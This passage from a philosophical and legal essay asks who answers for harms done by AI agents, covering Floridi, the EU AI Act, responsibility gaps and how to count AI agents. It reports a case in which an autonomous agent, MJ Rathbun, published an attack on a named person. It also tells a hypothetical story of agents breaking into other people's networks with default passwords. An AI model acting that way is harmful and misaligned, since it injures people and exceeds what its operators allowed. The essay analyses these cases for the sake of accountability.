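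In the case of the boats, a fourth boat tied up alongside three others on the river Merwede, where at most three boats could moor side by side outside the harbours. In 1931 the court held only the fourth responsible, because moving away was much harder for the other three.

The two cases differ in how easily each party could have put things right, not in causation or intention. All four boats were needed to make the illegal row of boats, just as all three cyclists were needed to make the illegal row of bicycles, and neither the first three crews nor the first two cyclists intended to form an illegal row.

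The boats are an awkward example for Floridi because his stated ground for excusing someone completely is that they had no part in what happened, and the three moored boats did have a part in it. He accepts that applying the scheme takes judgement, and he allows for intermediate cases, where responsibility is proportionate to a person's ability to avoid the outcome. For example, if two cyclists are chained together and riding to a locksmith when a third joins them, the chained pair cannot easily separate, so they should bear less responsibility than an ordinary pair.

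In the payment system, the manager and the engineer are like the cyclists, because either could have closed the gap in a few minutes by changing a setting. The employee who signs off the payments is more like the crew of a moored boat, because he has little time for each payment and no control over the approval rule. Assigning responsibility according to who could easily have fixed the problem would therefore protect him from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, whereas holding everyone fully responsible would not.

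The test also helps with the MJ Rathbun case. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, and OpenClaw's developers could have changed the default file that invited it to rewrite its own personality. Each model provider saw only fragments of the agent's work, so intervening would have been much harder for them. The operator was also arguably reckless in letting a belligerent agent publish posts about named people that the operator had not read. Floridi would judge the operator for that in the ordinary way, since his scheme adds to individual responsibility rather than replacing it.

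### Is shared responsibility fair, and does it work?

Floridi proposes holding everyone who contributes to a harm fully responsible for it, however many others contributed. This is his answer to a common complaint about the system view, that if everyone is responsible, nobody is. He shares the worry and writes that "distributed" too often turns into "diffused". If 50 people split the responsibility equally, each would have 2% and could safely ignore it. He also expects that the more people will have to answer for a harm, the more likely one of them is to call for caution.

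Floridi offers no data to support this prediction about behaviour. Many people on the Ariane 5 project could have exposed the fault and none did, although nobody had told them in advance that each would answer for the whole rocket. The prediction also depends on someone pursuing all 50 people, and a regulator with a small staff may pursue only the two who are easiest to find.

Floridi argues that the scheme is realistic because people already use a cruder version of it. They blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for their subordinates' mistakes, even those the leaders knew nothing about. He would spread that responsibility across everyone who contributed. But leaders usually accept the risk of blame along with their power and salary, while a junior engineer would bear it without a leader's power or salary.

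Floridi partly agrees with another objection, that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. He says that some situations are tragic and that people find themselves responsible for outcomes they could not have avoided. In other cases, announcing the rule publicly makes the scheme fairer, because people know it before they act, as Dutch cyclists do. The scheme aims to prevent harm, not to punish people for acts that turned out badly.

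Advance warning helps only those who can act on it. Floridi acknowledges in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign far more easily than a young employee can. The employee in the payment system might know that he will be held responsible for every fraud but still need the job. Floridi concludes that someone must evaluate the circumstances intelligently. That is sensible, but it leaves that person to resolve much of the unfairness.

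The scheme could also make people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, in case a third joined them, and one reckless cyclist could force a careful one to leave. Careful people would then bear most of the burden of keeping everyone safe. Floridi replies that the reckless remain individually responsible for their recklessness, that incentives can even out the burden, and that the others can put pressure on them, as two cyclists might complain to a third who got them fined. He also admits that the scheme could stifle innovation if people avoided anything they could not control, and suggests encouraging reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business.

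Open-source software shows how serious this could be. A volunteer who publishes a free charting library cannot know which agents will use it or for what. If she were fully responsible for everything they did with it, she would be wise to stop publishing. The decision about the boats would excuse her, because she cannot easily put things right. Once the scheme excuses everyone in her position, only the people who could readily have prevented or corrected the harm remain responsible. This is close to the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues favour for those best placed to prevent harm, and it is easier to defend than full responsibility for everyone.

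### What narrow descriptions leave out

Floridi's second step is to identify the network, and drawing its boundary too tightly excuses people who should have been included. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists often do this because their training rewards it. Students learn to consider only a program's inputs and outputs. Researchers then try to make the program itself fair, although fairness is a property of the courts or employers that use it.

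Selbst and colleagues' main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court if released before trial. In a hypothetical case, the score recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its developer can truthfully say that it recommends release equally often for both. The judge follows the recommendations for the first group but detains a quarter of those recommended for release in the second. As a result, the judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 45 of every 100 in the second. They call the developer's mistake the framing trap, because the guarantee covered the score but not the judge's decisions.

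"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes four more traps. The portability trap is assuming that a tool designed for one setting will work in another, even if the new setting is just a different court. The formalism trap is reducing fairness to a formula, although people disagree about what fairness means and the procedure often matters as much as the result. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around it, for example by making a judge defer more to numbers. The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may involve no technology.

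Selbst and colleagues describe the framing trap as a problem for fairness, but it is also a problem for accountability. The developer can show that the score met its guarantee, and the judge can say that she used her own discretion, as the law allows. Both accounts may be true, but neither explains why one group spends more time in jail. A forum that wants an explanation has to ask how the score and the judge's discretion interacted.

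Including everything would defeat the purpose of a description. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the score and the judge's decision, and specifying which parts a guarantee covers. An engineer could follow this modest advice.

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) looks at how such omissions enter a project before anyone writes code. It defines a misabstraction as a representation that leaves out critical information about its setting and causes problems when people use the result there. The case is a tender from the Dutch public employment service, UWV, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The researchers concentrated on six of the 17 documents in the published tender, those that set out the system's requirements, and found something important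 missing at each of four levels.

| Level | What the tender left out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Any measure of how good the matches must be | The system works worse for some groups, and nobody notices |
| Daily operation | Any clear way for caseworkers to see why the system made a match | Caseworkers cannot challenge bad matches |
| Organisation | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | Poor recommendations go uncorrected |
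| Institutions and law | Any reference to anti-discrimination law | The supplier has no instruction to test for bias |

These gaps can make one another worse even when each party acts reasonably given what it knows. If caseworkers cannot see why the software made a match, they may not complain to the developers, who may then assume that the software is working well.

De Troya and colleagues show that people made decisions with foreseeable consequences well before any software existed. If the matching system later discriminated, an investigator who started with the algorithm could miss the officials who wrote the tender. The study does not show that those consequences occurred, because UWV had not yet built the system. De Troya and colleagues also accept that the service may already have had a complaints office and a general commitment to obey discrimination law.

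De Troya and colleagues' case also weakens any simple advice to "look at the whole system". The tender covered both technical and social matters and dealt with security and privacy in detail, but it still left out discrimination. The researchers conclude that choosing what to cover is political, because whoever has the power to describe a system decides whose problems the description includes.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

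The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns part of the system view into law by giving different duties to different parties, most importantly providers and deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that a deployer is broadly an organisation that uses AI in the course of its business.

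The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers use in hiring. Broadly, the provider must manage the risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works in practice. Each party therefore answers mainly for what it controls. This division is closer to the decision about the boats than to the one about the cyclists, since nobody has full responsibility by default.

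A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. According to a summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider's duties then pass to the deployer, but the original provider must cooperate and hand over necessary information.

Dividing duties by role can leave gaps. In the payment system, the supplier of the checkers and the company that set the approval rule could each do their job properly and still let the fraud through. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its components, covering the information and technical help each side needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels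 think tank, warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, and agents such as MJ Rathbun rely heavily on those tools.

These duties will also arrive later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. National regulators received their enforcement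 powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), in practice enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority.

The Omnibus also strengthened the links between the roles by adding fines for an original provider that fails to cooperate and for parties that fail to make the required agreements. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images, and accidental generation does not count. One image could therefore put both the provider and the deployer in breach, for different reasons.

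The Act would have done little for Scott Shambaugh. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, is not a deployer under the Act. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies to open-source autonomous agents. An entire arrangement of people and software can therefore fall outside the Act, even though the Act was designed for such arrangements.

### When nobody can be held accountable

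*No One to Blame*, the study that applied 20 diagnostic questions to MJ Rathbun, asks whether some arrangements make accountability impossible. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues think that in some arrangements no available actor can explain itself, submit to judgement and face consequences, so a forum has nobody to question. They argue that earlier researchers, including Nissenbaum and Cooper, mostly treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

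They built their list of conditions in stages. A search of an academic database in March 2026 produced 472 results, and after screening these and following up citations they selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical specialists, seven legal and seven concerned with the social side of AI. The result was 20 conditions in nine categories. In plain terms, the categories are:

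- too many contributors
- actors that nobody can punish
- unclear or unfamiliar rules
- systems that nobody can understand or trace
- actors without moral capacities
- oversight that cannot keep up
- blame-shifting
- claims that AI is beyond anyone's control
- commercial pressure

The interviews showed that practitioners often did not know about the ethical guidelines and professional standards that applied to their work, a problem none of the 15 papers had discussed. A regulator who responded by publishing another standard would achieve little. The researchers also found eight ways one category contributes to another. For example, companies keep their systems secret for commercial reasons, which makes harm harder to trace.

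Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues tested the list on OpenClaw, using the project's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. OpenClaw had hundreds of contributors but no designated owner, its licence disclaimed all liability, and nobody had a central switch to turn its agents off. The three conditions they did not detect were commercial pressure, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and people deferring to the machine's judgement.

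The figure of 17 sounds worse than it is, because almost any present-day AI system would fail three of the questions: whether the actor is a legal person, whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or experience consequences. This includes a system in a well-run hospital with a named doctor in charge. The researchers did not apply the questions to a system of that kind, so nobody knows what an ordinary score would be. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system and that public documents may not show everything. They also drew their papers from a small search of one database and reused interviews from a broader project. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring agreement between independent coders.

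Their claim that accountability can be impossible "regardless of effort" also applies only to effort within the existing arrangement, and they say that people could resolve most of the conditions by changing it. An organisation can deal with confusion among its staff by naming who is responsible for what. New liability rules or heavier penalties could deal with other conditions, although companies that benefit from the present rules may resist. MJ Rathbun had an operator all along, and a register of owners might have identified them.

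A few conditions would remain unmet under any arrangement, because no law can give an AI system the ability to experience punishment or remorse. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues suggest that in such cases governments should make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict the use of these systems.

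## Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

Strict liability settles who pays for a harm, but not whether anyone deserves blame for it. Some philosophers think AI will sometimes cause harms that seem to call for blame, but for which nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*.

### Matthias's learning machines

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. People who use a machine as its manual describes are in control of it and are responsible for the results, such as a house burned down with a candle. If the machine does not work as described, for example if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither is to blame and society bears the loss. This would be the case if a vehicle on Mars fell into a hole while a NASA technician was steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

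Suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the technician can point out that no command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing. Matthias applies the same reasoning to a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its maker cannot prevent them all without stopping it from learning.

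Matthias thinks programmers have lost control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can check every line, but someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves, because nobody can read its weights to see what it has learned. If the network keeps learning while in use, the tests go out of date. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he concludes that morality and law must deal with the gap in responsibility.

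### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when an AI does it.

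The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could not foresee. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their adult children do. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

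The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow thinks people can sensibly blame only something they could punish, and that punishment requires real suffering. People would also have to feel that they had wronged the machine if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. A machine that met these conditions would count as a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Sparrow instead expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them.

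The two articles together support this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. A machine that learns or chooses for itself can do things that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. Its makers and users are therefore not to blame for those things.
4. A machine is to blame only if people could punish it, and they can punish only something that can suffer.
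5. No machine in prospect can suffer in the right way.
6. The machine is therefore not to blame either.
7. Some of the harm that such machines do still calls for blame.
8. Some harm therefore calls for blame that nobody can properly bear.

The claim about suffering is disputable, since companies cannot suffer either and List's conditions for moral responsibility do not include the ability to suffer. But there is little reason to think that today's AI agents have moral judgement of their own, so they would probably not be morally responsible under List's conditions either.

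It is more doubtful that makers and users are innocent whenever they could not predict what a machine would do. The lift's maker cannot know which executive it will strand, but can know that it will eventually strand someone. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it is very close to Johnson's argument that people who release an unpredictable program have knowingly taken a risk.

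The argument also needs a reason to think that anyone should be blamed at all. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician loses a vehicle in a sandstorm, and he says little about why losing a self-steering vehicle is any different. Sparrow gives a reason for deaths in war. He thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the people killed in it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that is and why they did it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. His reason does not obviously apply to lesser harms, such as a missed meeting.

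### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability, or blame for wrongdoing. There can also be gaps in moral accountability, the duty to explain one's actions to others; in public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain theirs to a forum; and in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. Learning machines make these gaps worse, but a large bureaucracy with simple software can have them too.

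Their "moral accountability" is closer to answerability, and their "public accountability" is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. Changing the level of description could help with all four gaps, but not equally.

| Gap | Example | What a change of level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Reveal a careless decision made earlier, but not create fault where everyone took care |
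| Moral accountability | A doctor cannot explain an AI diagnosis to her patient | Let her explain why she relied on the system, but not why it produced that diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A government agency uses a private company's AI, which outsiders cannot easily examine | Close much of the gap, if the forum examines both organisations and can demand their records |
| Active responsibility | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits of a system | Show them in advance whom their work could harm, but not make them care |

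In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) doubts that these problems belong together. Better explanations of an algorithm's decisions could improve public accountability but still leave a victim with nobody to blame. Da Silva uses "responsibility gap" only for a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. On this definition, a gap can exist even when somebody is partly to blame.

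### Kiener's lorry driver

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but the child's parents would rightly be appalled if he told them that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

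Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. Strict liability can make people pay or face punishment, but strict answerability requires only that they answer. Floridi's faultless responsibility also doesn't require fault, but its main purpose is to get a network to correct itself, while Kiener is concerned with what people owe the victim.

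Kiener defends the idea by drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason for doing something remains when a person fails to do it. Parents who cannot take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians becomes a duty to do the next best thing for the family. Kiener claims only that this is the best explanation of the case. The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

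Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer to anyone who was hurt, and so must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Having more people involved does not reduce each person's duty to answer. But if Carol had only built a faulty backup system that never switched on, she would not have to answer for the crash, because she would not have helped cause it.

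This creates a dilemma, because victims cannot question everyone who contributed, and Kiener thinks that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone suitable to volunteer, so that others can question that person without injustice. He also suggests that it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility. If so, the choice is less arbitrary, which weakens the dilemma. The Dutch court's ruling on the boats suggests that victims could also sensibly start with whoever could most easily have put things right.

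Unlike Matthias, Kiener gives victims someone to turn to, but his reply is less effective against Sparrow. The commanding officer could explain why she sent the aircraft out, but perhaps not why it bombed soldiers who were surrendering, and the soldiers' families would want to know both. Kiener argues that if people had a fair practice of answering to one another, they would need blame only when the answers revealed a fault. That is plausible for the skidding car, but after a deliberate massacre many people would still think it mattered that there was no culprit.

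### Blame at one remove

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, stay with blame and argue that a responsibility gap is impossible. On their definition, a gap exists exactly when two conditions hold:

1. An artificial agent, which may be a machine or an organisation, did something for which blame is fitting.
2. Nobody can blame any human being for it.

They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that blame cannot be fitting when it is impossible to blame anyone.

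This proves less than they claim, because it shows at most that blame must have some possible target, which need not be human. If a company can deserve blame, as some philosophers think, both conditions could hold. The argument also doesn't apply to Da Silva's definition, which requires only a strong feeling that someone should bear more responsibility. People can have that feeling even when blame is not fitting.

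Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why gaps seem to exist. People may assume that a terrible outcome must be someone's fault when it was an accident. They may also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is still to blame for getting into it. Similarly, the blame for what a machine does may belong to the people who made it possible, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a machine injures a worker because a factory's safety officers neglected a precaution, the officers are to blame even though the staff running the machine have an excuse. Someone who uses a machine to avoid blame is also to blame for doing so.

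They also reject Sparrow's comparison of the machine to a human who commits a war crime. A machine without moral judgement is more like a young child, and nobody thinks there is a gap in morality when a toddler breaks a window and isn't blamed.

In place of responsibility gaps, they propose "control gaps". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and a machine that lacks it may still be able to imitate it. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They judge the shortfall by the risk to other people. A drunk driver poses an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver whom the sun dazzles does not, even if she has an accident. The people behind a machine have a duty to close any control gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to do it:

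- give the machine moral judgement of its own
- ensure that its operators understand it and can intervene effectively
- build in safety barriers, such as a fixed limit on financial risk
- restrict where it can be used, as regulators do when they keep drones away from built-up areas

In the hypothetical payment system, the employee approves payments too hurriedly to have much real control over them. On this view, if a fraudulent payment gets through, most of the blame should go to whoever set his workload. The company could reduce the risk by stopping the agents from sending large sums to new accounts.

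The main difficulty is deciding which risks are morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the limit on acceptable risk may be stricter for machines than for people, but they do not say where it lies. If a machine kills someone even though everyone kept the risk within the limit, they would call the death an accident. Sparrow might reply that they have only given the gap another name. But he would have to show that the death calls for blame, and his argument about just wars does that only for deaths in war.

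### Old problems in a new form

Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), and in a 2025 article with the same title, that AI's responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, the problem is whether collective agents can be responsible, which philosophers already ask about companies. If AI systems are moral agents without responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders hold, or are not moral agents at all, as Johnson holds, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands.

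Da Silva describes a case that shows how a gap could arise in a collective without any AI. A three-member committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. It will do so only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. The members might vote like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Supports the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
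| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The firm cuts pay although every member opposed it. An employee who feels wronged may find no member to blame, and some philosophers conclude that she should blame the firm itself. The case supports Llorca Albareda's view that such gaps are not unique to AI. But Da Silva also uses it to show that a gap does not require many hands, since three people are enough.

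Reducing the responsibility gap to the problem of many hands works best for large projects, such as a self-driving car with hundreds of developers. Matthias gives a smaller example, a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. If a hobbyist had designed, built and trained the dog alone, there would be no problem of many hands, but it would still be unclear whether the hobbyist could be to blame for a gait nobody predicted. Even where the reduction succeeds, people still have to solve the problem of many hands.

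Llorca Albareda agrees that AI adds something new, because people must now answer for large, complex databases and for the criteria used in training, and because AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

### Does the choice of level create the gap?

Matthias describes the lift's program, what the lift has learned and where it goes. He mostly leaves out the decision to sell a lift that learns by trial and error, the wording of the manual, and whether a caretaker could override the lift. At his level of description, nobody had control over what happened to the executive, but a broader description would include several people who could have chosen differently. Some responsibility gaps therefore result from the level of description chosen.

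A broader level of description can also change what people are to blame for. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon causes may still control the risk of it. The commander could therefore be to blame for taking that risk. But recklessness is usually a lesser wrong than deliberately killing people who are surrendering. On Da Silva's definition, the broader description may shrink the gap without closing it.

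If everyone took all reasonable care, no one was at fault, so no level of description will reveal a fault. People may still disagree about whether the harm calls for blame, but adding observables to the description will not settle that disagreement.

### Who is left to answer for MJ Rathbun?

If the operator ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the operator is responsible on all these accounts. The accounts differ more if the agent wrote and published the post without direction, which Shambaugh considers most likely.

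| Account | Who is left to answer or take the blame |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if neither the operator nor the developers could have predicted or controlled the attack |
| Sparrow | The operator, if the agent was like a stray shell; nobody, if it really chose its target |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | The operator, who had a weak excuse, could not fully explain the attack and had done little to prevent it |
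| Kiener | The operator, and probably OpenClaw's developers and the model providers |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | The operator, indirectly, for poor supervision, and perhaps OpenClaw's developers |
| Llorca Albareda | The many people involved, if the agent cannot be responsible; otherwise a collective agent |

Matthias's argument does little to excuse the operator, because he accepts that people can inspect and correct information that a program stores in readable form. The agent's personality was in a text file that the operator could have opened at any time. Even if the first post came as a surprise, the complaints that followed gave the operator a reason to stop the agent.

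Sparrow compared the weapons of 2007 to artillery and applied his argument only to much more autonomous ones. MJ Rathbun is harder to classify because it chose whom to attack, but it had been instructed to blog about its work and not to stand down, which made an attack on somebody more likely.

Of these accounts, Kiener's implies that the most people owe Shambaugh an answer. It depends on a broad assumption that everyone who develops or uses AI has a duty to guard against the harms normally associated with it. That clearly covers the operator, but whether volunteers who give software away have a duty to protect strangers from insulting blog posts is less clear. Having many people who owed an answer also did little to help Shambaugh until one of them came forward.

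Control gaps fit the case better, because they can exist before anyone is hurt. Someone could have objected to the operator's lack of supervision on the day the agent started, before it submitted any code to matplotlib.

Before the operator was known, The Shamblog described the agent as "of unknown ownership". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish between being unable to find out who is to blame and there being nobody to blame. Shambaugh had the first problem, though it may have looked like a responsibility gap.

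### Where the parties really disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "responsibility". Matthias uses it both for being able to explain one's conduct and for deserving praise or blame, and mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Sparrow uses it to mean deserving praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment. For Kiener it means owing an answer, and for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks it means deserving blame. Kiener can therefore accept that nobody is to blame for the skidding car, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept that Carol and Dan owe the victim an explanation.

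Oimann and Tollon trace another part of the dispute to an older question about what makes people responsible. On one view, people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, whatever anyone thinks of them. On the other, responsibility comes from the practice of holding one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon found that, of the seven authors they examined, all those who believed in the gap, including Sparrow, held the first view. The two who held the second, Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, did not think there was a gap. They thought the practice could adapt to new technology.

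An obvious problem with the second view is that small children would not become blameworthy even if most people began to blame them. The view's supporters usually reply that blame must also be fitting, but then they have to say when it is fitting to blame someone for what a machine did.

Two disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. The first is whether people who knowingly release an unpredictable machine can use its unpredictability as an excuse. Matthias largely accepts the excuse, while Johnson rejects it. Johnson has the better argument, because people who know that a machine is unpredictable have a reason to limit what it can do.

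The other question is what to do about harm that occurs even though everyone took care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would treat it as an accident, while Kiener would still require people to answer for it. Sparrow would ban weapons that are likely to leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument Da Silva discusses, thinks a responsibility gap can be desirable, because letting a machine make a tragic choice spares people the anguish of making it themselves. For example, a hospital might let a program decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. The doctors might be relieved, but the family of the patient who didn't get it would still want someone to explain the decision.

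## Which unit counts as the AI agent

Matthias's lift and Sparrow's aircraft were each a single physical object, so anyone who wanted to stop it knew what to switch off. AI agents are rarely as easy to identify. The agent MJ Rathbun depended on a virtual machine, models from several companies, a personality file and a GitHub account. Someone who says "the AI did it" could mean any or all of these.

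Floridi and Sanders argued that whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer can see. A court or company that wants to correct an agent must also decide where one agent ends and the next begins. At least five units could count as the agent: a model, an instance, a persona, a team or a deployed service. An instance is a single run of a model, such as one chat. A persona is a character that saved notes and instructions carry from one run to the next. A team is a group of instances that share a task and may use models from different companies. A deployed service is the whole product that a company offers under its own name.

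| Unit | What a sanction would touch | Whom or what it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everyone who uses the model, if its developer withdraws or retrains it | An operator who gave harmful instructions and can switch to another model |
| Instance | One run, which may already have ended | The operator, and other instances with the same instructions |
| Persona | The saved notes and instructions | Backup copies, and the model that acted on the instructions |
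| Team | Every instance working on the task, if someone can trace them all | Whoever set the task, and outside services that gave bad advice |
| Deployed service | The company's product and income, and all its customers | A user who misused the service, and agents that people run for themselves |

If one of the model providers had withdrawn its model because of the attack on Shambaugh, all its customers would have lost access, while MJ Rathbun would have carried on using other providers' models. The provider could have closed the operator's account instead, but that would have penalized the operator. Deleting the personality file would have come closest to removing MJ Rathbun, but the operator could have restored the file from a backup.

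Companies face the same problem with their own agents. If a checker in the invented payment system approves a fraudulent invoice, the company can shut down that instance and start another. The new instance will run the same model with the same instructions, so it will probably approve the next such invoice too.

### Why human ideas of individuality fit badly

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* that people think about AI using a concept of the individual that they developed for humans. A person's body and mind always travel together, so nobody asks which of them reached the top of Everest, but the parts of an AI system can separate. Kulveit compares AI to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk can fall without the others, but the whole grove can reasonably count as a single organism.

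The same model can produce a polite assistant, Claude, or a sneaky character that Kulveit calls Fraud. With enough data, developers could probably recreate either character on a different model. Sanctioning the model would therefore affect characters that had done nothing wrong, and sanctioning the character might fail because someone had moved it to another model.

Kulveit thinks the human idea of an individual causes two opposite mistakes. People expect an AI system to be more consistent than it is, and they overlook the possibility that separate systems will act alike because developers trained them in similar ways. He asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fight. A real fight is hard because one brain controls both hands. Similarly, if both checkers in the payment system run on the same model, they may miss the same fraud, even though the company counts them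 as two.

These are analogies, not measurements, but AI training can produce the same effect. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes how developers could let Claude and GPT take turns writing and then train them on a shared reward, as if they were one player. Two runs of a single model could also work on separate parts of a maths problem and share a reward if the combined answer was right. So a group of AIs with common goals need not correspond to one model or one company.

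One reader of Kulveit's essay suggested that if AI has no clear individuals, people should think less about blame and more about designing better systems. That does not follow for MJ Rathbun's operator, who was responsible for the same instructions however many AIs carried them out.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner's Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the homeowner taps "Yes". Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some of the AIs consult a service based on GPT-7, while a group of small Qwen agents examines the router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. Some AI had entered default passwords and connected the house to other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The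 FBI agents say this is a crime.

The records do not show who did it. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that claims its AIs only relayed users' data. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of Claude had authorised one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. Investigators could count one Claude or 18, and they could treat the Qwen agents as separate culprits or as parts of something larger.

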